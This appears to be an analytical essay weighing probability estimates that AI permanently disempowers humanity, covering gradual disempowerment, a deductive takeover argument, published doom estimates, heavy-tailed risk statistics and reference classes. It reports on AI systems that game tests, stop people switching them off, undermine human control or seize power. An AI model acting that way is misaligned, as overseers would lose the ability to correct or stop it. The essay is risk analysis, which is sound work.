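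Even a small disadvantage would matter if it lasted. Suppose two groups of investors start with equal wealth. One lets its AI systems invest without human oversight and earns 10% a year, while the other insists on oversight and earns 8%. After 50 years, the cautious group owns about 29% of the combined wealth. If oversight cut its return to 5%, it would own about 9%. This could happen without anyone going bankrupt or breaking a law. But if oversight cost nothing, or if governments imposed it on everyone, the cautious group would keep its half. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much human oversight costs, which Kulveit and colleagues do not measure.

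International rivalry makes universal rules harder to agree on. Duvenaud expects politicians of every party to promise voters protection from automation and then find that they can't deliver it. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to resist in the others. Companies that grow rich on AI can lobby governments and advertise to the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies would make matters worse. A government could respond to mass unemployment by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Duvenaud expects many of them to become full-time activists competing for a larger share, and governments to restrict protest to keep order. Similarly, a government with the power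 to suppress harmful AI propaganda would have more control over everything else its citizens hear.

These connections could also help people. Voters who still had political power could use it to protect their economic position, and AI systems that served them faithfully could warn them and help them organise. But Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Duvenaud is more cautious in the interview, saying that AI will strengthen both the harmful incentives and people's ability to coordinate against them, and that it is "not at all clear" which will prevail in the long run. The argument does not seem able to establish much more than that at present.

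### Harms that build up until a shock

Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms ends differently. In a 2024 paper quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, she describes "a boiling frog scenario", in which society slowly loses the resilience it would need to survive a shock. For example, online fraud might weaken trust in banks while fake videos discredit elections and hackers keep damaging the power grid. A country could survive any one of these, but together they might weaken it so much that it is destroyed by a war or financial crash from which a healthier society would have recovered.

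If accumulated damage made society less able to withstand shocks, the historical record would understate the risk. Suppose a severe shock comes every 20 years on average, and each has a 1% chance of causing irreversible collapse. Accumulated damage could raise that chance to 20% without making shocks more frequent. Somebody who counted the shocks that society had already survived would not notice the change.

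The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither the damage nor the shock. In it, the economy may grow quickly and public services may improve while people lose the ability to direct either. This matters to Martin because voters dislike fraud and power cuts and tend to demand action. Schubert's point about underestimating people's responses is therefore a stronger objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to a series of changes that most people welcome. But her scenario does not require AI that can do nearly all human work, so it could begin sooner and with weaker systems.

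### A deductive argument for permanent disempowerment

An argument published in the journal AI & Society in 2024 takes another approach. It consists of five premises from which the conclusion follows logically, so a critic has to say which premise is false. In shortened form, they are:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, somebody will build it.
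3. If somebody builds it, at least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
4. If a misaligned system with this capability exists, at least one will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If one tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because "capable" here means that the system would succeed if it tried. This definition makes the first premise harder to establish, since the AI would have to be able to defeat governments, armies and any AI systems on their side. The second premise rests on commercial and military incentives, and on the expectation that falling computing costs will eventually allow many groups to build such systems. That expectation also supports the third premise, because only one of those groups has to get alignment wrong.

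The argument depends most on its fourth premise. A system counts as misaligned if its aims differ at all from its designers' aims, so one that merely games its tests would qualify. This makes the third premise easy to accept, but a system with an unwanted goal won't necessarily try to overpower humanity. To explain why it would, the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. For example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have a reason to stop people from interfering.

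Humans also have reasons to seek power, but most don't try to rule the world, and AI motives may be as mixed as human ones. The argument's answer to this objection is that current training methods give a system a clear final goal, the reward it learns to maximise. That is open to dispute, because rewards can shape a system's habits without becoming its goal. Still, the fourth premise has some recent support. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), writes that training agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

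A reader can turn the argument into an estimate by judging how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the probabilities. If the fifth premise is certain and the other four are given 80% each, the result is 41%. If the fourth is instead given 10%, the result falls to 5%. Either figure is a minimum, because humanity could also lose control in ways the premises do not cover.

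Gradual loss of control is one of those ways, since it does not require AI to turn against people. Someone who accepts both the deductive argument and Kulveit's has reason to worry whether or not researchers solve the alignment problem. But Ruth can't use the 41% to support her 50%, because the two numbers are estimates of different things.

### What the high estimates measure

The best-known high estimates also cover different outcomes. Besides Duvenaud's, they include a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces figures Christiano published in 2023, where "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The last two rows come from Christiano's statement of September 2026.

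| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, 2025 | "almost everything that I value has been destroyed" | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity will "gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI" in a way that leads to extinction | Mostly 2030–2040, with the last deaths in 2040–2050 | 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "AI takeover" | No date given | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "most humans die" | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
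| Christiano, 2023 | "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Christiano, 2026 | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" through a rapid acceleration in AI | Next year | 4% |
| Christiano, 2026 | The same | Next three years | 15% |

Only Critch's estimate is specifically for the gradual route. He calls it an "additional" 50%, on top of the probability he assigns to other dangers. His estimate is for extinction, which makes it a stronger claim than Ruth's. Most of that probability depends on events before 2040, so much of the world will know within fifteen years whether he was badly wrong.

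Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. His main reason for such a high number was competition. He argued that every animal has had to either evolve into something its ancestors would have found alien or die out, and that to avoid both, humanity would need to do what no other group of beings has done. He is not known to have revised his figure.

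*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the three parts of Christiano's 46%. AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points, less than half of the total. Another nine are for most people dying in other ways around the time powerful AI arrives, such as in a more destructive war. The remaining 15 are for humanity ruining its future by some other means during a period of rapid change, for instance by "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

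Christiano's takeover figure combines 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. If all of that 7% and all of the separate 15% for other kinds of ruin counted as gradual loss of control, the total would be 22%, less than half of the headline figure. This count is generous, since people could create a dystopia without handing any power to AI. Christiano also warned that his figures were rough, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

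He has since published new numbers, but they don't update the old ones. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. His statement on joining put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, or about 6% in each of the second and third years if disaster hasn't already struck. He plainly considers the near-term danger serious, but he doesn't say whether he still holds the 46% estimate.

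The new estimate also concerns a fast catastrophe. Christiano fears that AI will take over AI research and then improve itself so quickly that six months bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so. People wouldn't have time to lose control gradually. If anything, a high chance of sudden takeover makes a slow one less likely. If Ruth accepts a 22% chance that a sudden takeover comes first, she has to believe that gradual loss of control would happen in about 64% of the remaining futures to keep her 50% estimate for it.

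Ruth's estimate depends on four steps. AI that can do nearly all work more cheaply than people has to arrive this century, institutions have to hand most of their work over to it, people have to fail to correct this in time, and the loss has to be permanent. She reaches 50% if she gives each step about 84%, assuming the earlier ones have happened. That is not an outrageous figure for any one step, but she has to be that confident about all four, in a society unlike any that has existed. Martin could reach 2% by giving each step 38%. Or he could agree with her about three of them and give a 3% chance to people failing to correct the problem, which would require great confidence in their ability to respond.

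### Kings, aristocrats and the outside view

Ruth thinks the outside view supports her too. Martin counts predictions of collapse and finds that most failed, while she looks at what became of groups whose power outlasted their usefulness. Duvenaud's English aristocrats are one such group. As he understands it, they missed out on the new wealth and even ended up slightly poorer, although they knew many of the entrepreneurs. His other main example is the monarchy. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but their successors kept the title and became figureheads, with little freedom to act and a small share of the wealth.

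Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who similarly argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology is changing fast. On this view, humanity would be in the position of a king. People might legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but they would no longer produce its wealth or make the decisions. If powerful groups usually lose their place, then a forecast of lasting human control needs a special explanation, rather than a forecast of its loss.

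This list has one clear advantage over Martin's, because it records things that happened to people rather than predictions about them. But Duvenaud chose cases in which the old elite lost, and a base rate would also need cases in which it didn't lose. For example, the Duke of Bridgewater made a fortune by digging a canal to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family still owns a large part of Mayfair. Nobody in the dispute has counted how many landowners adapted as they did.

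The examples also differ greatly in how badly the losers fared. Most English aristocrats lost power slowly, to other people, and stayed comfortable, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to ruin. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Indigenous peoples in North America. They point out that many of these cultures are flourishing artistically today but have little influence over the states around them. Those peoples first lost much of their population and most of their land. Ruth's reference class, if it is one, therefore includes both aristocrats whose incomes fell and peoples who were conquered. It gives her some reason to expect a loss of influence, but it is a poor guide to how bad that loss would be.

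### Why would owners let control slip?

The main objection to the gradual argument is that AI systems will have owners. If the systems faithfully do what their owners want, Wiblin asked, won't all the profits flow to humans and leave them more powerful than ever? Critics add that even if most people lose their jobs and political influence, the heads of the leading companies and governments would have every reason to protect their own position. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate with one another, and honest AI advisers could tell them where events were heading. They conclude that, at worst, a small group of people would end up with too much power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

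Duvenaud first replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Like Schubert's commenters, he cites the First World War, and he adds that attempts to avoid such a conflict can contribute to it. He also mentions clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is poor. Giving each producer an obedient AI would not help, because anyone who switched to better material would still lose viewers to those who didn't. This is a good answer to the idea that faithful advice would be enough, but it is less convincing about a handful of leaders who deal with one another repeatedly and whose own power is at stake.

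His second reply is that ownership is only as secure as the institutions that enforce it. He imagines people living in luxury for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling, until something basic such as land or energy becomes scarce. By then, a family's acre might support millions of simulated minds, and the institutions running the economy might regard the family's claim to it as selfish. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share forever. Keeping humans alive would cost such an economy very little, and he accepts that it might continue to respect their property.

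This second reply is also hard to reconcile with the date. The economy would have to grow almost 10% a year from now on, about three times the recent world rate, to become a thousand times larger by 2100. AI could conceivably bring such growth, but at 3% a year the same expansion would take more than 230 years. People could lose political influence much earlier, as Duvenaud expects. The more extreme stage, in which they compete with machines for land and energy, would come within Ruth's century only if growth speeds up a great deal.

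Duvenaud also doubts that everyone would get a faithful AI. Governments already have good reasons to prevent AI from helping terrorists, and they might extend those restrictions to anyone organising an effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while citizens had limited versions. This is plausible, but it supports the critics' conclusion more than his own, because the officials would still be in charge.

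Gradual loss of control is perhaps most plausible if AI systems are reliable enough for people to trust with important decisions but not honest enough to warn them about the consequences. Critics doubt that this would last, because people could set vast numbers of AI researchers to work on the problem during the years in which they were losing control. Ruth might reply that customers and politicians often prefer an adviser who flatters them, so companies would have little incentive to supply a blunter one. There is some sign that the public will hear the warning from other sources. By October 2026 gradual disempowerment had reached mainstream news, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) reported researchers' advice to start preparing now.

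The objection doesn't defeat Ruth's argument, but she needs to exclude some futures from her 50% estimate, which is for a loss of control to AI systems. If obedient AI left fifty people in control of the world, for example, nearly everyone would have lost their influence to those fifty people.

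## The case for giving most weight to the worst outcomes

Ines thinks policy should depend mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be, so she doesn't have to decide whether the owners of AI would let themselves lose control of it. Her distrust of records that contain only mild outcomes comes from the study of wars, pandemics and financial crashes. This reasoning supports her views on AI policy better than it supports any claim about how likely a catastrophe is.

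### How a heavy tail makes a record look mild

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that about 20% of people in Italy owned 80% of the land. It has a minimum size, m, and an exponent, a, which sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^a, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The average size is am/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

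Suppose disaster sizes follow a power law with a minimum of 1, perhaps in thousands of deaths, and a tail exponent of 1.1. The average size is 1.1/0.1, or 11, but about 93% of disasters are smaller than that, and half are smaller than 1.9. Only about 0.6% exceed 100, but they account for about 63% of the average. A record of 20 disasters has an 88% chance of including none above 100, and the expected average in such a record is about 4 rather than 11. A record would need about 110 disasters to have an even chance of including at least one above 100.

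The worst cases contribute much less to the average when the distribution is thin-tailed. If disasters followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 11, those above 100 would contribute only about 0.1% of the average, and 20 cases would give a fairly good estimate of it. A record of only mild disasters is therefore reassuring about the average only if there is some other reason to think the tail is thin.

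Wars are a well-studied example. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to more than 16 million in the Second World War. The sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.53 (1.53 in Clauset's notation), which has an infinite average. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) finds a similarly heavy tail but caps losses at the world's population, because real losses can't be infinite.

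The relative peace since 1945 could be due to chance, though many people think the world has become more peaceful. Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large, and found one about every six years from 1823 to 1939 but only one every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain this "long peace", he kept the historical dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful, even though the chance of a war being large never changed. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be convincing evidence of a change.

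In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, gives an average wait of 136 years between wars that kill at least ten million people. At that rate, there is about a 60% chance of going seventy years without such a war. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, a few decades of relative peace "means nothing statistically". It quotes a nineteenth-century historian who believed that wars were dying out, partly because his country had just gone nearly forty years without one.

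"Nothing" is too strong, because a heavy-tailed record can show that the world has changed. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and found that the pattern had changed around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. Clauset ruled out only a dramatic change after 1945. But it takes a lot of data to show a change in a heavy-tailed record. Martin's list of failed predictions is much shorter than Clauset's list of wars, and most of its entries have no measured size.

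### Taleb's case against single-number forecasts

Covid brought these ideas into public debate. In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions without reliable data, and that June he and two colleagues wrote that Covid forecasting had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that forecasters should not have offered a single number for something as variable as pandemic deaths, and that their critics should not have concluded much from the failure of such forecasts.

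Their reason is that sample averages are unreliable when a distribution has a heavy tail. The average settles extremely slowly as the sample grows, and if the tail exponent is 1 or less, it never settles. Using data on 72 pandemics, they estimate that the exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1. Even with an exponent of about 1.13, which roughly matches Pareto's 80/20 split, they say it would take 100 trillion observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

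They trace the heavy tail to the way a disease multiplies. Suppose an outbreak grows from one case to e^r cases, where the total growth r is uncertain. If r follows a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds any value y is e^(−λy). The outbreak exceeds x cases only if r exceeds ln x, which has probability e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ). The number of cases therefore follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of λ, which is heavy-tailed even though the distribution of r is thin-tailed.

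Ioannidis and his colleagues had written that in most of the hardest-hit places, the daily risk of death from Covid for someone under 65 was about the same as that of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and his co-authors also objected to this comparison, because car crashes are not contagious. Deaths from driving rise roughly in proportion to the number of drivers, whereas infections can multiply because each one can cause more.

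Taleb and colleagues see little sense in waiting for more data about a threat of this kind, because the event that provides the data may be the one that does the damage. Dutch engineers build dykes for extreme floods, including floods higher than any on record, and pay little attention to the average sea level. Where survival is at stake, Taleb and colleagues want evidence that something is safe before people accept it. They compare using ordinary cost-benefit analysis in such cases to using it to decide whether to play Russian roulette. Six people who each play once for a large prize may make a good average profit, but one person who keeps playing will eventually die. They demand evidence of safety only for systemic threats that multiply, since they accept that some claims about risk are frivolous.

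Ines thinks gradual loss of control meets those conditions. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist, so the process does reinforce itself. But the dyke builders can estimate extreme floods from earlier floods, and Taleb and his co-authors had data on 72 pandemics. Nobody has comparable data for estimating the tail for AI.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument about AI, and therefore has to start with a judgement about probability, even though the case for caution was supposed to rest on not knowing one. It argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of its arrival within five years. A critic replied that the chance for any single decade should start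 well below 1% and rise only with evidence. The critic is right that uncertainty doesn't justify any particular number, but it is odd to treat a decade in which several companies are trying to build superintelligence as if it were any other decade.

### Hits and false alarms

Taleb and his co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade" in passing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on it, and two colleagues replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) that their tournaments had never been meant to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had funded the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organisers chose events that were roughly 10% to 90% likely.

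Their main argument was that precaution relies on hidden judgements of probability. Anyone who dismisses a fear as frivolous must have judged it too unlikely to matter. Without such judgements, a determined group with a frightening enough story could block any technology. They give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. Calling a process "multiplicative" doesn't show how likely it is to start.

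Tetlock and his colleagues used signal detection theory to show the tradeoff between missing real threats and raising false alarms. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. Anyone can raise the hit rate by sounding the alarm more readily, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. Better forecasters have fewer false alarms for the same hit rate. The figures below are hypothetical but loosely based on tournament results.

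| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Skill helps a good deal in the first row but very little in the last. A government determined to miss almost no real threats would respond to at least nine in ten harmless ones, even if superforecasters advised it.

Whether that is sensible depends on how many of the threats are real. Suppose ten out of 1,000 possible threats are real. If a government with superforecasters raises its hit rate from 84% to 99%, it will catch 1.5 more real threats on average, and respond to about 396 more harmless ones. This is worth doing if missing a real threat is worse than about 264 false alarms. If only one in 1,000 is real, missing it has to be worse than about 2,660 false alarms.

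Ines could say that losing civilisation is worse than either number of false alarms. That is a good answer for cheap precautions, such as paying for research. It is much weaker for drastic ones, since acting on a false alarm can cause real suffering, as the sterilisation campaign in India did. To know which precautions are worth taking, she needs at least a rough idea of how many threats are real, which is the hidden judgement Tetlock and his colleagues had in mind.

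Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle extreme risks, and they expected the benefits of their methods to shrink as events became rarer. It might take centuries to learn who was well calibrated about such risks. The tournaments used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980, while one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998. These scores are almost the same, although the second forecaster thought the disaster 100 times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such questions, which would give the two forecasters penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. That would be fairer, but it still couldn't reveal the difference between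 them until the disaster happened.

Forecasts of how large an event will be are harder still to score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules can miss arbitrarily large differences between tails. Roughly, a forecaster can mix a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into a thin-tailed one, which hardly changes the expected score but gives the forecast a heavy tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) contains a stronger version of this result.

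Scoring forecasters only on disasters would not solve the problem, because a forecaster who always predicted disaster would score very well. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) partly solves this by giving extreme cases more weight while still counting ordinary ones. That works for variables such as rainfall, where there are many cases of both kinds. This research supports Taleb's doubts about anyone who claims a proven record of forecasting the size of extreme events, but it does not show that a probability for a clearly defined event is meaningless.

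### Probability and expected loss

In their answer to Tetlock, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, concentrated on the difference between how likely a loss is and how large it is on average. A forecasting tournament might ask whether a war will kill more than 100,000 people. An insurer or a government also needs to know how far beyond 100,000 the deaths might go. If P(x) is the chance that the loss exceeds x, the expected loss from events beyond a threshold K is

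K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is what the expected loss from events beyond the threshold would be if they were all exactly at the threshold. The integral adds the expected loss in excess of the threshold. For the disasters with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.1, the chance of exceeding 100 is about 0.63%, so the first term is about 0.63. The integral is about 6.3, ten times as much. A forecaster who knew the probability exactly but used only the first term would underestimate the expected loss from events above 100 by a factor of 11.

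The probability of a large loss can fall while the expected loss from such cases rises. Taleb (2020) shows this in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. By his formulas, if the average loss stays fixed while the spread parameter rises from 1 to 3, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 7%. The share of the expected loss that comes from such cases rises from 69% to 93%, so reporting only the falling probability would be accurate but dangerously reassuring.

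The 2023 reply also rejects the language of false positives in favor of the language of insurance and risk. This makes some sense, since people don't regard fire insurance as a mistake just because their house hasn't burned down. But insurers estimate how often houses burn down before they set premiums, and a homeowner who ignored that frequency wouldn't know whether a premium was reasonable.

Taleb and his co-authors asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It might not, but Tetlock and his colleagues had already offered a better example, in which an American president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019. A change of that size could justify buying masks or preparing hospitals, even if nobody could forecast the number of deaths.

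A good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't qualify someone to estimate open-ended losses, as Taleb's side argues. But Tetlock's side is right that nobody can do without probabilities. The formula in the 2023 reply confirms this, because both its terms depend on them. Neither side has shown that anyone can estimate the probabilities of very rare events well.

### When the catastrophe is a yes-or-no event

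Taleb's 2020 paper describes a case where this dispute does not arise. If the loss is the same however far an event goes beyond the threshold, the expected loss is that loss times the probability of crossing the threshold. Ruth and Martin's question fits this case, because humanity either will or will not have permanently lost control to AI by 2100. Their estimates of 50% and 2% are probabilities that it will have, so a heavy tail in the harm AI could do is no reason to raise either of them.

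Suppose AI causes one accident a year, and accident sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. If the exponent is 2, the average accident has a size of 2. If the exponent is 1.1, the tail is heavier and the average is 11. AI would then be much more harmful on average, but we couldn't tell from this whether people could still take decisions back from the systems that make them.

A heavy tail makes a catastrophe more likely if the catastrophe is a larger version of events that people have already measured. Taken literally, the curve Clauset fitted to wars implies about a 2.5% chance per century of a war with four billion battle deaths. A thin-tailed curve fitted to the same wars would put the chance at practically zero. Such a war would be about 240 times as deadly as the worst on record, so the 2.5% deserves very little trust, but the form of the reasoning is sound. It doesn't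 extend to loss of control, because no one has a scale that measures both automating a payroll department and losing control of the state.

Taleb might not accept that the event is yes-or-no. He argues that words such as "collapse" and "disaster" have no definite meaning when outcomes are heavy-tailed, because such events have no typical size. He is right to warn against vague forecasts, and disempowerment does come in degrees. But a forecaster can set a threshold and estimate the chance of crossing it. Differences beyond the threshold already count towards how much a loss of control would matter, so Ruth shouldn't also raise her 50% because of them.

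Part of Martin's argument still holds because of the same distinction. If he had 20 predictions of catastrophe comparable to the one about AI, each with a 50% chance of coming true, all 20 would fail about once in a million times. With a 5% chance they would all fail 36% of the time, and with a 2% chance, 67% of the time. A record of 20 failures would therefore be strong evidence against a rate of 50% but would barely help in choosing between 5% and 2%, however heavy the tail of severity. How much the record showed would depend on whether the predictions were really comparable.

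Ines has a better argument about what to do. If Martin's 2% were a chance of human extinction, it would mean about 166 million expected deaths in today's population, and a policy that halved the risk would prevent 83 million of them. Those figures don't apply directly to loss of control, which might kill nobody, but a permanent loss would affect every later generation. Martin could therefore keep his 2% and still support expensive precautions. Ines can fairly call 2% "far too high" if she means that people shouldn't accept such a risk, but the stakes aren't evidence that the true figure is higher.

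Precautions can have disastrous consequences too. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), imagines that people slow AI research out of caution and then die in a pandemic that a more advanced AI could have cured. Both disasters are as bad as can be, so Ines would have to compare how likely they are.

### Uncertainty about the risk itself

People can also be unsure what the probability is. Unlike a spread in severity, this uncertainty affects the figure they should give. Suppose Ines thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 3% or 50%. The arithmetic mean of the three is 17.7%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 2.5%. She could sound like a moderate pessimist or like Martin, depending on which average she reported.

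The arithmetic mean is the right average to use when placing a bet. Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 machines, a thousand at each of the three levels of risk, and can't tell them apart. It should expect 1 + 30 + 500 failures, or 531, which is 17.7% of the machines. If it based its premiums on the geometric mean, it would collect only enough for about 75 claims and go bankrupt. The same rule applies to a single case, such as one civilisation. The overall probability is the average of the possible probabilities, each weighted by its chance of being right.

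Bates, who has a background in health economics, reached a much lower figure for AI than most people worried about it. The essay's headline estimate is a 1.6% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, given that somebody invents AGI. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in the subject and split the path to catastrophe into six steps, following a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In shortened form, with the average answer to each, they were:

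| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than attractive but misaligned AI | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% |
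| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%. Both figures are far above 1.6%.

The lower number came from simulating 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. A single low answer makes the product low, because none of the other answers can exceed 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, before the sixth is included. About half the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

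Bates then summarised the 5,000 worlds by the geometric mean of their odds, which produced the 1.6%. Using odds instead of probabilities treats values near 0% and 100% alike. (For Ines's three possibilities, this method gives 3.0%.) Readers correctly objected that if these are worlds humanity might be living in, fair betting odds require the arithmetic mean, which was about 9.7%. In Bates's own results, the 5% chance of living in a world with a risk of at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 1.6% Bates reported for all the worlds together.

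The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and its defenders say it has done well at that in practice. Although Bates's data came from a survey, most of the simulated worlds combined answers from different people, so they were nobody's actual forecasts. Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers to different steps are related, as they would be if someone who expected alignment to be hard also expected AI to be hard to contain.

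Multiplying each respondent's six answers and then taking the geometric mean across respondents gives about 2.3%. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall risk, the geometric mean of their answers was ten times that. They may not have fully assumed the earlier steps when they answered the later ones, or they may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. The low answers also had a large effect on the 1.6% estimate, which rose to about 7% when Bates removed the lowest tenth of them at a reader's suggestion.

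The essay later won a third prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates had also asked readers not to put too much emphasis on the 1.6%. The essay's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on which average is right, was to find out whether humanity is in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because the two call for different policies. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to stay safe, while in a low-risk one they might treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics.

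Martin should check whether his 2% is his overall estimate or only the figure he finds most plausible. If it is only the most plausible figure, and he gives Ruth a 10% chance of being right about 50%, his overall estimate should be 6.8%. If Ruth gives him the same 10% chance of being right, her estimate falls only from 50% to 45.2%. Ines can press Martin harder on this than on the severity of the outcome, because it bears directly on his forecast. To stay at 2% overall, he can give Ruth's figure at most a 4% chance of being right, even if he thinks the risk is otherwise zero.

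## Which past cases are a fair comparison

Martin's list of failed predictions and Ruth's list of displaced groups could both be accurate, yet they support opposite conclusions. Taking an outside view requires choosing a reference class, and the method includes no rule for choosing one.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also arises outside AI. If a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons, an insurer who compares him with other smokers will get a different figure for his risk of a heart attack than one who compares him with other marathon runners. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this affects all the main accounts of probability, though people usually treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. The main accounts include the one on which a probability is somebody's degree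 of belief, so Martin can't escape the problem by saying that his 2% is only an opinion.

### Four classes and their base rates

The table below gives rough counts for four reference classes that people have proposed for AI. The last column shows the forecast from each count under Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in s of n cases, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. The rule starts by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so with no cases it gives 50%.

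| Reference class | What counts as a case | Cases | Losses | Chance of loss in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doom | A forecast that something would wreck civilisation by a date now past | About 20 | 0 | 5% |
| General-purpose technologies | An invention that changed work across the economy | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Groups that lost their economic role | A class or people whose work or office others stopped needing | 3 | 3 | 80% |
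| Arrival of a more capable species | A human species that shared the world with *Homo sapiens* | 3 | 3 | 80% |

A "loss" means a wrecked civilisation in the first row, humans permanently losing control in the second, a group losing most of its influence in the third, and extinction in the fourth.

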